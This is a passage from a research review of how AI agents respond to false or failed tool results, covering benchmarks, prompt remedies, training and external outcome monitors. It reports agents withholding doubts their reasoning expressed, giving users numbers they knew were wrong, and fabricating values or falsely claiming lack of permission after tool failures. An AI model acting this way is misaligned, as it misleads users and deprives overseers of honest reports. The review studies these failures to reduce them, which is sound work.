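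The arithmetic problems show a similar pattern. One asks for the logarithm of 637.1 to base 2.5, which is about 7.05. If the program returned 9.16, which is 30 per cent too high, an agent could notice the error without the tool, because 2.5 to the power of 7 is about 610 and the answer must therefore be just above 7. Running the same code again would return 9.16 again, because the error was the same on every call. But the test altered every number the program printed, so an agent could also have exposed the error by asking for 2 + 2, which would have returned 5.2. Agents adopted 57 per cent of the false logarithms and only 13 per cent of the false sums. Across all the problems, they adopted 56 per cent of false numbers with the correct sign and 15 per cent of those with the sign reversed.

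### Is it a mistake to believe the tool?

An agent that prefers a search result to its own memory may be following a good policy. Without a tool, the 14 models answered an average of 54.7 per cent of the search questions correctly. If a normal search is wrong 5 per cent of the time, and its errors are unrelated to the model's, then in 1,000 questions the search would be right and the model wrong about 430 times, and the reverse would happen about 27 times. The search would therefore be right in 94 per cent of the cases where only one of them was. An agent that always accepted the search result would do well in ordinary use but very badly in this experiment, where every search was wrong.

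The adoption and override rates measure how agents respond once the data are bad, so they can't be used to estimate how often agents go wrong in practice. The models had less excuse for accepting wrong results in arithmetic, which they got right 85.3 per cent of the time unaided and could have checked with little effort, and they had no such excuse for naming "11" as chancellor.

The prompt told the agents to use the code tool to solve the problem, which probably increased their trust in it. In a further test with six models, Yang and colleagues put the same false numbers in the user's message instead, and adoption fell from 40.2 to 1.8 per cent. The agents in that version also had no tool and no instructions to use one, so the source of the numbers was not the only difference. For search results, it made little difference whether they came from the tool or the user.

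Agents are also less able to check a report from another model, because they often can't see the original document. In a test with questions about long texts, seven models received a report in which one decisive sentence was false. They adopted the false answer 94.7 per cent of the time.

### Doubts that the user never hears about

An agent that isn't sure which source is right can still tell the user that the sources disagree. Yang and colleagues found that agents rarely did. Of 25,659 final answers that contained false content from a search or a program, only 4.2 per cent included a warning. Most of those warnings came from one model, Muse Glimmer 30B, which warned users in about half of its search runs. Without that model, the figure is 1.5 per cent.

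The agents' reasoning often contained more doubt than their answers. Two versions of the Chinese model Qwen3 that write out their reasoning produced reasoning that cast doubt on the result in 50 and 59 per cent of the search runs in which they adopted a false answer. For arithmetic, the figures were 88 and 96 per cent. The reasoning included the correct number in 73 and 64 per cent of these arithmetic runs, but the models still gave the user the wrong one.

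It is less clear how common this is in other models. GPT and Gemini models provide only summaries of their reasoning, and often provide none. Two small GPT-5.4 models expressed doubt in 4 to 15 per cent of the available summaries. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in 63 per cent of its search summaries, but only 43 of 519 runs had one. The doubts counted include remarks about rounding and formatting, so not all of them mean that the model suspected a false value.

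Xu, Pedersen and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses*, looked for signs of doubt in a model's probabilities instead of its words. They used a small model, Qwen3-8B, in a simulation of a shop's customer service, and changed one tool result at a time. Some results gave a payment method that didn't belong to the customer. When the correct method had appeared earlier in the conversation, the model assigned the false one a lower probability than the true one in 30 of 31 cases. There was no clear effect when the result gave a false order status, which could be recognized as wrong only by reasoning about the conversation.

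A lower probability did not lead to a different action. Xu and colleagues looked at cases in which the model had been at least slightly uncertain about its next action. The false payment method changed the most likely action in none of 16 such cases, while an explicit error changed it in 15 of 22. This result matches Kraishan's finding that agents respond mainly to error messages, although it comes from one small model.

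### Recovery after one fault and after many

*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports the most pessimistic results on recovery. Its benchmark, ToolMaze, is built from 270 simulated tools, such as ones for looking up share prices or booking flights. Each fault is either explicit or silent, and affects either one call or the whole task. An agent counts as having recovered if it retries after a temporary fault, finds another route after a permanent one, or stops sensibly when no other route exists.

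| Duration of the fault | Recovery from explicit errors | Recovery from silent errors | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 81.4% | 27.7% | 53.8 |
| Whole task | 38.1% | 17.6% | 20.5 |
| Average | 59.8% | 22.6% | 37.2 |

The average difference is about 37 percentage points, though Zhu and colleagues describe it as a drop of about 37 per cent. In relative terms, agents recovered from silent errors 62 per cent less often. The agents did better in these tests because the prompt had warned them that tools might fail.

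*When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), seems to contradict this. It starts from runs in which an agent had correctly answered a question from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. The researchers replaced one important tool result with a wrong one, then let the agent continue with tools that returned unaltered results. In 87.5 per cent of the runs they judged, the agent still reached the correct answer. In 54.8 per cent, it did so without acknowledging that the earlier result was wrong, like the agent that happens to check another hotel site.

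Three explanations for the difference are worth testing: the faults lasted for different lengths of time, the models were different, or the tasks were.

*Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence about duration. It also used HotpotQA, and it varied the duration while keeping the model and questions the same. The table shows how closely the answers of one model, Qwen2.5-7B, matched the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 100.

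| What the searches returned | Score |
|---|---|
| Correct evidence throughout | 44.8 |
| Misleading evidence early on, then correct evidence | 39.1 |
| No evidence | 22.3 |
| Plausible but wrong evidence throughout | 9.5 |
| Unrelated paragraphs throughout | 4.7 |

Early misleading evidence lowered the model's score by about 6 points. Misleading evidence throughout lowered it by 35, and the model then did worse than with no evidence. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern when they gave the model school mathematics problems and a calculator. It solved 83 per cent of the problems with a working calculator, 52 per cent without useful results and 14 per cent with false results.

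How long the corruption lasts explains much of the difference. The 87.5 per cent figure comes from runs with one false result, while Yang and colleagues falsified every search. But duration can't explain all of it, because ToolMaze agents recovered from only 27.7 per cent of silent errors that affected a single call.

Differences between the models tested explain some of the remaining variation in results. In the ICML study, GPT-4.1 recovered 94 to 98 per cent of the time, and Llama 3.3 70B 71 to 78 per cent. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4o withstood a single false first result much better than Qwen2.5-7B did, but when every result was false, GPT-4o's score fell from 65.8 to 2.8. Weak models don't explain ToolMaze's low scores, because the newer and stronger models it included also had trouble with one silent error. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed about 76 per cent of the tasks when the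 tools worked and 28 per cent after a silent error in one call. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 69 to 43 per cent.

A model can answer many HotpotQA questions from memory. *Are Tools All We Need?* (2026) found that, of the questions a small Qwen3 model answered correctly with the help of a tool, it could also answer 88 per cent by reasoning without one. No model, however, can remember the output of a simulated share-price tool. Memory alone also doesn't explain the recovery in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. The model scored only 22.3 without evidence and 39.1 when correct evidence followed the misleading evidence, so most of its recovery must have come from the later search results.

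That suggests the second way. An agent working on a HotpotQA question keeps searching, and a later article may contradict the false one even if the agent suspected nothing. In ToolMaze, an agent that has looked up a price normally moves on to the next step. Calling the tool again would return the correct price, but the agent has no reason to do that unless it notices the error. The ICML study also included only runs that had originally succeeded, which makes its recovery rate higher than it would be for all runs.

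The most likely explanation for the conflict is that agents recover well from a wrong result when they receive correct evidence on the same point anyway, and poorly when they have to notice the error first. No study has tested this directly by varying whether agents receive that evidence. If this explanation is right, an agent that researches a question from many independent pages is much safer than one that looks up a single balance and makes a payment.

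### Does extra reasoning help?

Many models come in a version that reasons at length before it answers or acts. Studies conflict on whether this reasoning helps with false tool results.

Kraishan compared three reasoning models with non-reasoning versions from the same families. The reasoning versions were 9.3 percentage points less likely to treat a fault as a problem, but 10.4 points more likely to change their next action. Recovery was about the same in both groups. Xu and colleagues cite earlier tests in which agents with explicit reasoning handled faulty tools worse, because they accepted false evidence and built a fluent argument on it.

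Yang and colleagues found the opposite for two sizes of Qwen3. With reasoning, both models adopted less plausible false content from every tool.

| Model | Search | Document summary | Running code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B, without reasoning | 81.9% | 42.2% | 52.2% |
| Qwen3 30B, with reasoning | 63.1% | 32.5% | 39.4% |
| Qwen3 235B, without reasoning | 75.7% | 38.6% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3 235B, with reasoning | 57.7% | 35.5% | 19.2% |

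(For summaries of documents whose content the models already knew, the override rate rose slightly with reasoning, so the benefit isn't uniform.)

Much of the conflict may arise because the studies counted different things. Kraishan measured noticing by what the agent wrote after the tool result, so an agent that noticed an error but didn't mention it was counted as having missed it. In Yang and colleagues' search test, the reasoning versions of Qwen3 often expressed doubt in their reasoning but gave no warning in any of the 2,446 runs in which they adopted a false answer. The versions without reasoning warned in about 1 per cent of such runs. The Qwen pair also had the largest drop in noticing in Kraishan's experiment, 16.6 points. Reasoning could therefore make a model better at resisting a false result but less likely to mention the problem.

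Other differences may contribute. Most of the faults in Kraishan's comparison were explicit errors, which hardly test how well a model judges content. One of the three reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1, sometimes wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, so they never ran. One study compared three pairs of models and the other compared two, so neither result is strong evidence about reasoning models in general.

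### Larger and newer models

Larger models are usually modestly better at resisting false results. Zhu and colleagues compared six models whose sizes are public. For each tenfold increase in size, success on tasks with working tools rose by about 18 percentage points and recovery from faults by about 5.

Yang and colleagues also tried four larger commercial models on 90 of their search questions, with plausible false answers.

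| Model | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52.0% | 36.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.2% | 40.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 48.9% | 34.9% |

These rates are lower than the averages of 68.0 and 56.4 per cent for the original 14 models. Within one family, the smallest version of GPT-5.4 adopted 83.4 per cent of the false answers, the next larger version 72.0 per cent and the full model 52.0 per cent. The comparison is rough because the full model answered only a subset of the questions, once each. The override rates are especially uncertain because they rest on few cases, and the 95 per cent interval for Claude Sonnet 5 runs from 14 to 55 per cent. Size isn't decisive, since Gemini 3.7 Flash, a model built for speed, had an override rate of only 21.3 per cent on the full set of questions.

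By December 2026, newer models had replaced all four of these, and none of the experiments described here had tested the replacements. The older evidence gives reason to expect lower adoption rates from the newer models, but not to assume that the problem is gone. The comparison of how long faults last most needs repeating, because much of the direct evidence for it comes from even older models, such as GPT-4o and Qwen2.5.

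## Prompts, monitors and training that reduce misplaced trust

The easiest remedy for an agent that accepts false tool results is to add a line to its prompt, the standing instructions it receives with every task. Labeling the results, training the agent further and running separate checking programs take more work, and each helps with some faults more than others.

### Asking the agent to check

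Kraishan told two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, one with reasoning and one without, to check briefly after every tool call whether the result was what they expected. The instruction made no clear difference, as the agents treated 60.6 per cent of plausible wrong values as a problem without it and 59.6 per cent with it. Sun, Min and colleagues had found that a short disclaimer did help, but in the easier task of judging a single result on request.

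Yang and colleagues tried three more specific instructions on six models:

- Compare: before answering, compare the result with what you already know and with the limits set by the task.
- Verify: if the result conflicts with either, make one more check of a different kind, such as a search aimed at another source.
- Disclose: if the evidence conflicts, tell the user what the competing claims are and which one you used.

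| Instruction | False search answers adopted | Accuracy with correct search results | False summary claims adopted | False code results adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 94.2% | 39.0% | 40.2% |
| Compare | 67.6% | 90.9% | 29.3% | 31.2% |
| Verify | 70.0% | 94.2% | 35.2% | 30.4% |
| Disclose | 72.0% | 93.3% | 38.0% | 38.6% |

"Compare" lowered adoption most for searches and summaries, but it also made agents less accurate when the tools were right. Almost all of the lost accuracy in search came from one model, Qwen3 30B, which fell from 90.7 to 71.5 per cent. It may have searched less. In the runs with falsified searches, it saw the false answer on only 204 of 418 questions, compared with 381 under "verify". Many of the questions concern facts that change, so a model that relies on its memory will get them wrong.

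"Verify" is the better choice overall because it barely reduced accuracy. Its effect varied widely around the average, though. It cut GPT-5.4 nano's adoption of false code results from 60.4 to 31.3 per cent but had no effect on the same model in search. It had little chance to work in the search test because the follow-up searches were falsified too. An agent that finds one wrong web page among many good ones would probably gain more from a second search.

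### Requiring a status line

Sometimes a tool returns nothing usable but reports success. Suppose a user asks for an account balance and the tool returns "#Zx!!" instead of a number. An honest agent replies that the result was unreadable. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) counted three other replies as dishonest: inventing a balance, passing on "#Zx!!" as the balance, and falsely claiming that the agent isn't allowed to look up balances.

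The experiment used 1,024 questions about the records of fictional organizations. The agent had to call a tool, which returned the same unusable result however often the agent tried again. The main analysis covers the 688 questions that the tool was supposed to be able to answer, because a refusal might be truthful for the rest. The main model was Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to base its answer on the value the tool returned.

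| What the tool returned | Dishonest replies |
|---|---|
| "Success", with the value redacted | 45.3% |
| "Success", with unreadable text | 23.3% |
| "Success", with an out-of-date or unavailable value | 18.6% |
| "Success", without the necessary field | 14.0% |
| "Success", with no data | 8.1% |
| "Success", cut off before the value | 3.5% |
| An explicit error | 0% |

The average is 14.10 per cent with the instruction to rely on the tool and 10.17 per cent without it, so the instruction explains only part of the problem. Sethi and colleagues also read the standard prompts of nine frameworks for building agents, and none included instructions for what the model should do when a tool fails.

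One remedy makes the model write "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" on a line before its answer. The instruction says the model must choose FAILED if the tool returned no usable value, and gives examples such as an empty result, a redacted placeholder or unreadable text. Dishonest replies fell from 14.10 to 0.87 per cent. Of the 688 replies, 92 improved and one got worse.

With two instructions that told the model to verify the result but had no status line, 4.51 and 6.54 per cent of replies were still dishonest. Sethi and colleagues conclude that the model needs a named alternative to answering. That is plausible, but the most effective instruction also lists most of the faults in the test, and this list may have helped.

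The line worked less well in other companies' prompts. It reduced dishonest replies from 28.29 to 6.09 per cent with the CrewAI framework's prompt, and from 12.06 to 5.81 per cent with the smolagents prompt. A simple program can read the line and stop a failed lookup from going any further. Almost half of the replies without the line contained fabrications, so its absence is also a warning sign.

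The experiment's main weakness is that every result was unusable. A model that always wrote FAILED would have scored perfectly, so the test can't measure how often the instruction makes an agent reject good data. The labels also came from a related model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the researchers checked them against one person's judgment of 30 replies.

### Why the three results can't be ranked

The two tests used different faults and counted different things, so the figures of 0.87 per cent for the status line and 70.0 per cent for "verify" are not evidence that the status line works far better.

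| Test | What was wrong with the result | What the researchers counted | How the agent could succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kraishan | One plausible wrong value | Whether the agent treated it as a problem | Call the tool again, since later calls worked |
| Yang and colleagues | Plausible false content on every call | Whether the final answer contained it | Rely on its own knowledge or calculation |
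| Sethi and colleagues | Usually a visibly missing or damaged value | Whether the reply was honest | Admit that the lookup failed |

If a booking tool returns $90 for a room that costs $150, the status line is unlikely to help, because $90 looks like a usable value and the agent would write "OK". "Verify" might help, but only if the agent already suspects the price or finds a conflicting one.

### Labels on search results

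A search provider could mark doubtful results. Yang and colleagues added a label to each false search result and told the agents to consider it. Agents adopted 70.3 per cent of false answers labelled "low" reliability, 74.9 per cent of those labelled "high" and 75.4 per cent of those with no label. Labels naming a source, such as Reuters or Reddit, made a similarly small difference. No label had a statistically significant effect when agents were not told to consider it.

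The test made it hard for the labels to help because all the results in a search carried the same one, so an agent could not choose a "high" result over a "low" one. Labels might work better if they varied within a search, but the provider would first have to know which results are unreliable.

### Training on false results

Yang and colleagues also used four standard methods to train three models to resist false search results. The table shows the change in adoption in percentage points.

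| Training method | Qwen3 30B | GPT-OSS 20B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate successful runs with correct results | −1.2 | +12.1 | −6.1 |
| Also imitate runs that resisted false results | −4.5 | +9.7 | +4.4 |
| Prefer resisting a false result to accepting it | −4.8 | −1.4 | −1.1 |
| Reward correct answers | −2.5 | +2.4 | +0.8 |

Only the third method lowered adoption in all three models, and the reductions were small. Both kinds of imitation also reduced accuracy by 1 to 11 points when the results were correct. The experiments were small, with 258 example runs for imitation and 327 response pairs for the third method. The examples all came from Qwen3 30B, which may be why imitation worked so badly on the other two models.

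A simple classifier that read the models' internal activity could tell correct code results from false ones almost perfectly, even in runs where the model had accepted the false one. Yang and colleagues then shifted Qwen3 30B's activity slightly in the direction associated with false results. Adoption of false results fell from 58 to 45 per cent, and the model still got every problem right when the tool worked. A shift four times as strong reduced adoption to 3 per cent but also cut accuracy when the tool worked to 10 per cent.

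Training looks much more successful in *PALADIN*. Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025) trained models on more than 50,000 runs in which a tool failed and the agent recovered. When a tool fails in use, the system also looks up the most similar of about 55 stored failures and follows the recovery steps stored with it. With both the training and the lookup, Gemma 3 12B recovered from 89.7 per cent of failures, up from 23.8 per cent. Without the lookup, it recovered from 61.4 per cent.

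Recovering from these failures is different from resisting a false search result, because they were mostly ones an agent can detect, such as timeouts and error messages. The lookup can start only after the system has detected an error. GPT-5 also wrote the recovery steps, simulated the tools and graded the results, so part of the score may reflect how well the trained models matched GPT-5's idea of a good recovery.

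Two projects from 2026 added misleading results to training. *Learning to Act under Noise* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning with confusing users and faulty tools, starting with clean runs and adding more disturbances as the model learned to cope. On food-delivery tasks with these disturbances, Qwen3 8B's success rate was 11.75 per cent before training, 16.00 after ordinary training and 21.50 after training with disturbances. The model trained with disturbances also did slightly better than the ordinarily trained one when nothing went wrong. When every training run was disturbed, instead of at most half, the success rate was 13.25 per cent. The scores combine all the disturbances, so they don't show whether the model got better at spotting false values.

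In *BENCH2ROBUST*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) distinguished between kinds of fault and tested two remedies on a small model, Qwen3 4B. The first was a set of recovery notes, which included a list of which tools can replace which, rules for retrying or handing over to a person, and estimates of how often recovery works. The second was training on tasks where the right response was to retry, switch tools or stop. On 402 shop-service tasks with frequent faults, the model completed 20.1 per cent with neither remedy, 26.4 per cent with training alone, 36.9 per cent with the notes alone and 40.8 per cent with both.

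| Fault | Tasks completed with neither | With notes | With notes and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server error | 6.2% | 31.2% | 34.8% |
| Timeout | 12.4% | 32.5% | 38.1% |
| Stale value | 28.9% | 31.6% | 37.0% |
| False value | 33.8% | 29.2% | 39.8% |

The notes helped a great deal with explicit errors, including a 25-point gain for server errors. They apparently did slight harm with false values, where there was a 4.6-point drop and only training produced a gain. The figures come from one training run and have no error margins, so the drop could be chance, but the difference between it and the 25-point gain is harder to dismiss. The notes might help less in practice, because the system updated them after every task based on whether the task had succeeded, which a deployed agent often never learns.

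### A monitor outside the model

Sethi and colleagues found no dishonest replies when the tool itself reported an error, so they suggest converting silent failures into explicit ones before the model sees them. Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Outcome Monitors*, built something close to this. Their monitor works as follows:

1. A program collects records of tasks in which every tool worked.
2. For each tool, it looks for properties that hold in every record. For example, a price is always above zero, the flight number in the result matches the one requested, or the currency comes from a short list.
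3. When an agent later calls the tool, the program tests the result against these rules.
4. If the result breaks a rule, the program passes it on unchanged and attaches a warning. The warning gives the rule and the unexpected value, and lists tools that might supply the same information, including the original one for a retry.
5. The agent decides what to do.

In one case, a weather tool returned a temperature as text when it had always been a whole number, and the monitor's warning named that tool and a second weather service. The monitor needs no language model, and it learned its 15,041 rules from 400 tasks in less than two seconds. It would probably miss a hotel price of $90 that should have been $150, because $90 is a positive number in the right format.

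Panthi and Abdelfattah tested four models on 80 difficult tasks from ToolMaze, Zhu and colleagues' benchmark. Every task contained a silent fault, and no task was used to develop the rules that checked it. With the checks, completion rose from 35 of 320 runs (10.9 per cent) to 90 (28.1 per cent). A fifth model, MiniMax M3, completed 20 of 80 runs with the checks, up from 5. Most runs still failed, even though the prompt had already told the agents that tools might return unexpected data.

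Most of the benefit seems to come from the list of alternative tools. In a follow-up test with two models, Panthi and Abdelfattah attached a general caution to every tool result, either alone or with the list. The agents completed 29 of 114 runs with no caution, 30 with the caution alone and 43 with both. Explaining which rule the result had broken made no detectable difference, though the test could have missed an effect smaller than about 18 points.

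The agents could always call the alternative tools, but the tools' descriptions didn't list which ones could replace which. This fits the results from the recovery notes, which also contained a map of alternatives. A simpler remedy may be to put that map in the tool descriptions. In another test on the same tasks, agents that received the caution and list with every result completed 46 of 114 runs, and agents that received them only when the monitor found a fault completed 33. But every task in that test contained a fault, whereas in ordinary use a warning on every result would nearly always be false.

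### How many warnings are real

The monitor caught 79.6 per cent of the silent faults in a separate check and raised a false alarm on 1.39 per cent of good results. Suppose 1 per cent of results are faulty. Out of 100,000 results, it flags 796 of the 1,000 faulty ones and about 1,376 of the 99,000 good ones. By the same base-rate calculation as for the greenhouse alarms, the share of warnings that are real is

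796 / (796 + 1,376) = 37 per cent

An earlier version of the monitor, which checked only the format, caught 55 per cent of faults and flagged 18 per cent of good results, so only about 3 per cent of its warnings would be real. If only one result in 1,000 is faulty, the share of the newer monitor's warnings that are real falls to about 5 per cent.

The detection rate also depends on the fault. Panthi and Abdelfattah tested the monitor on eight more faults, taken from Wu's record of one personal assistant and written by someone who had not seen the monitor's rules. It caught only about 46 per cent of them. With one of the two models tested, it flagged 83 per cent of the faults that violated a rule about values but 22 per cent of those hidden in believable text. It caught an error page returned as data, the fault behind the invented "platform crisis", in 3 cases out of 10. The warnings did not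 raise the completion rate on these tasks, partly because the agents finished about two-thirds of them without warnings.

The false-alarm rate looks more dependable. The monitor flagged 0.80 per cent of recorded responses from 427 public tools, and some of the flagged responses contained real errors despite being marked as successful.

A false warning can lead an agent to abandon a good result. In 114 runs without faults, five succeeded only with the monitor and five only without it, so the average effect was zero. But at the unfavorable end of both 95 per cent intervals, the monitor raises the success rate by 11.25 percentage points on tasks with a fault and lowers it by 5.26 points on tasks without one. It would then help overall only if more than 32 per cent of tasks contained a fault (5.26/(5.26 + 11.25)).

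### Warnings and hard blocks

A system can also block a suspect result or the agent's next action instead of warning the agent. Panthi and Abdelfattah describe several systems that block tool calls, but they did not test any of them against their own warnings. They did test a second language model that reviewed each call before it ran. The reviewer raised the number of completed runs from 29 of 160 to 35, while the warnings raised it to 53 at about a seventieth of the added cost. The comparison was unfair as a test of catching bad data, because the reviewer examined the agent's requests and the faults were in the tools' replies.

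With the figures above, a monitor that blocks flagged results would refuse 1,376 good results to stop 796 faulty ones. By the rejection threshold, this is better than having no monitor if acting on a faulty result does more than about 1.7 times as much harm as refusing a good one. If only one result in 1,000 is faulty, that ratio rises to about 17. A weather lookup for a picnic wouldn't reach either ratio, but a large bank transfer easily could.

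Warnings let an agent look further and still finish the task. After a warning, the agents went straight to a listed alternative 49 per cent of the time, called some other tool 34 per cent, retried the same tool 14 per cent, and otherwise made no further calls. But a warning gives no protection if the agent ignores it, and Panthi and Abdelfattah do not claim that theirs makes irreversible actions safe.

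An owner can combine warnings on anything the agent reads with a block on payments or deletions until a second source confirms a flagged result. The block would still miss any fault that the monitor misses. A fixed limit on the size of the action, like the loss limit in Wang and Saxena's simulated market, doesn't depend on detecting the fault.
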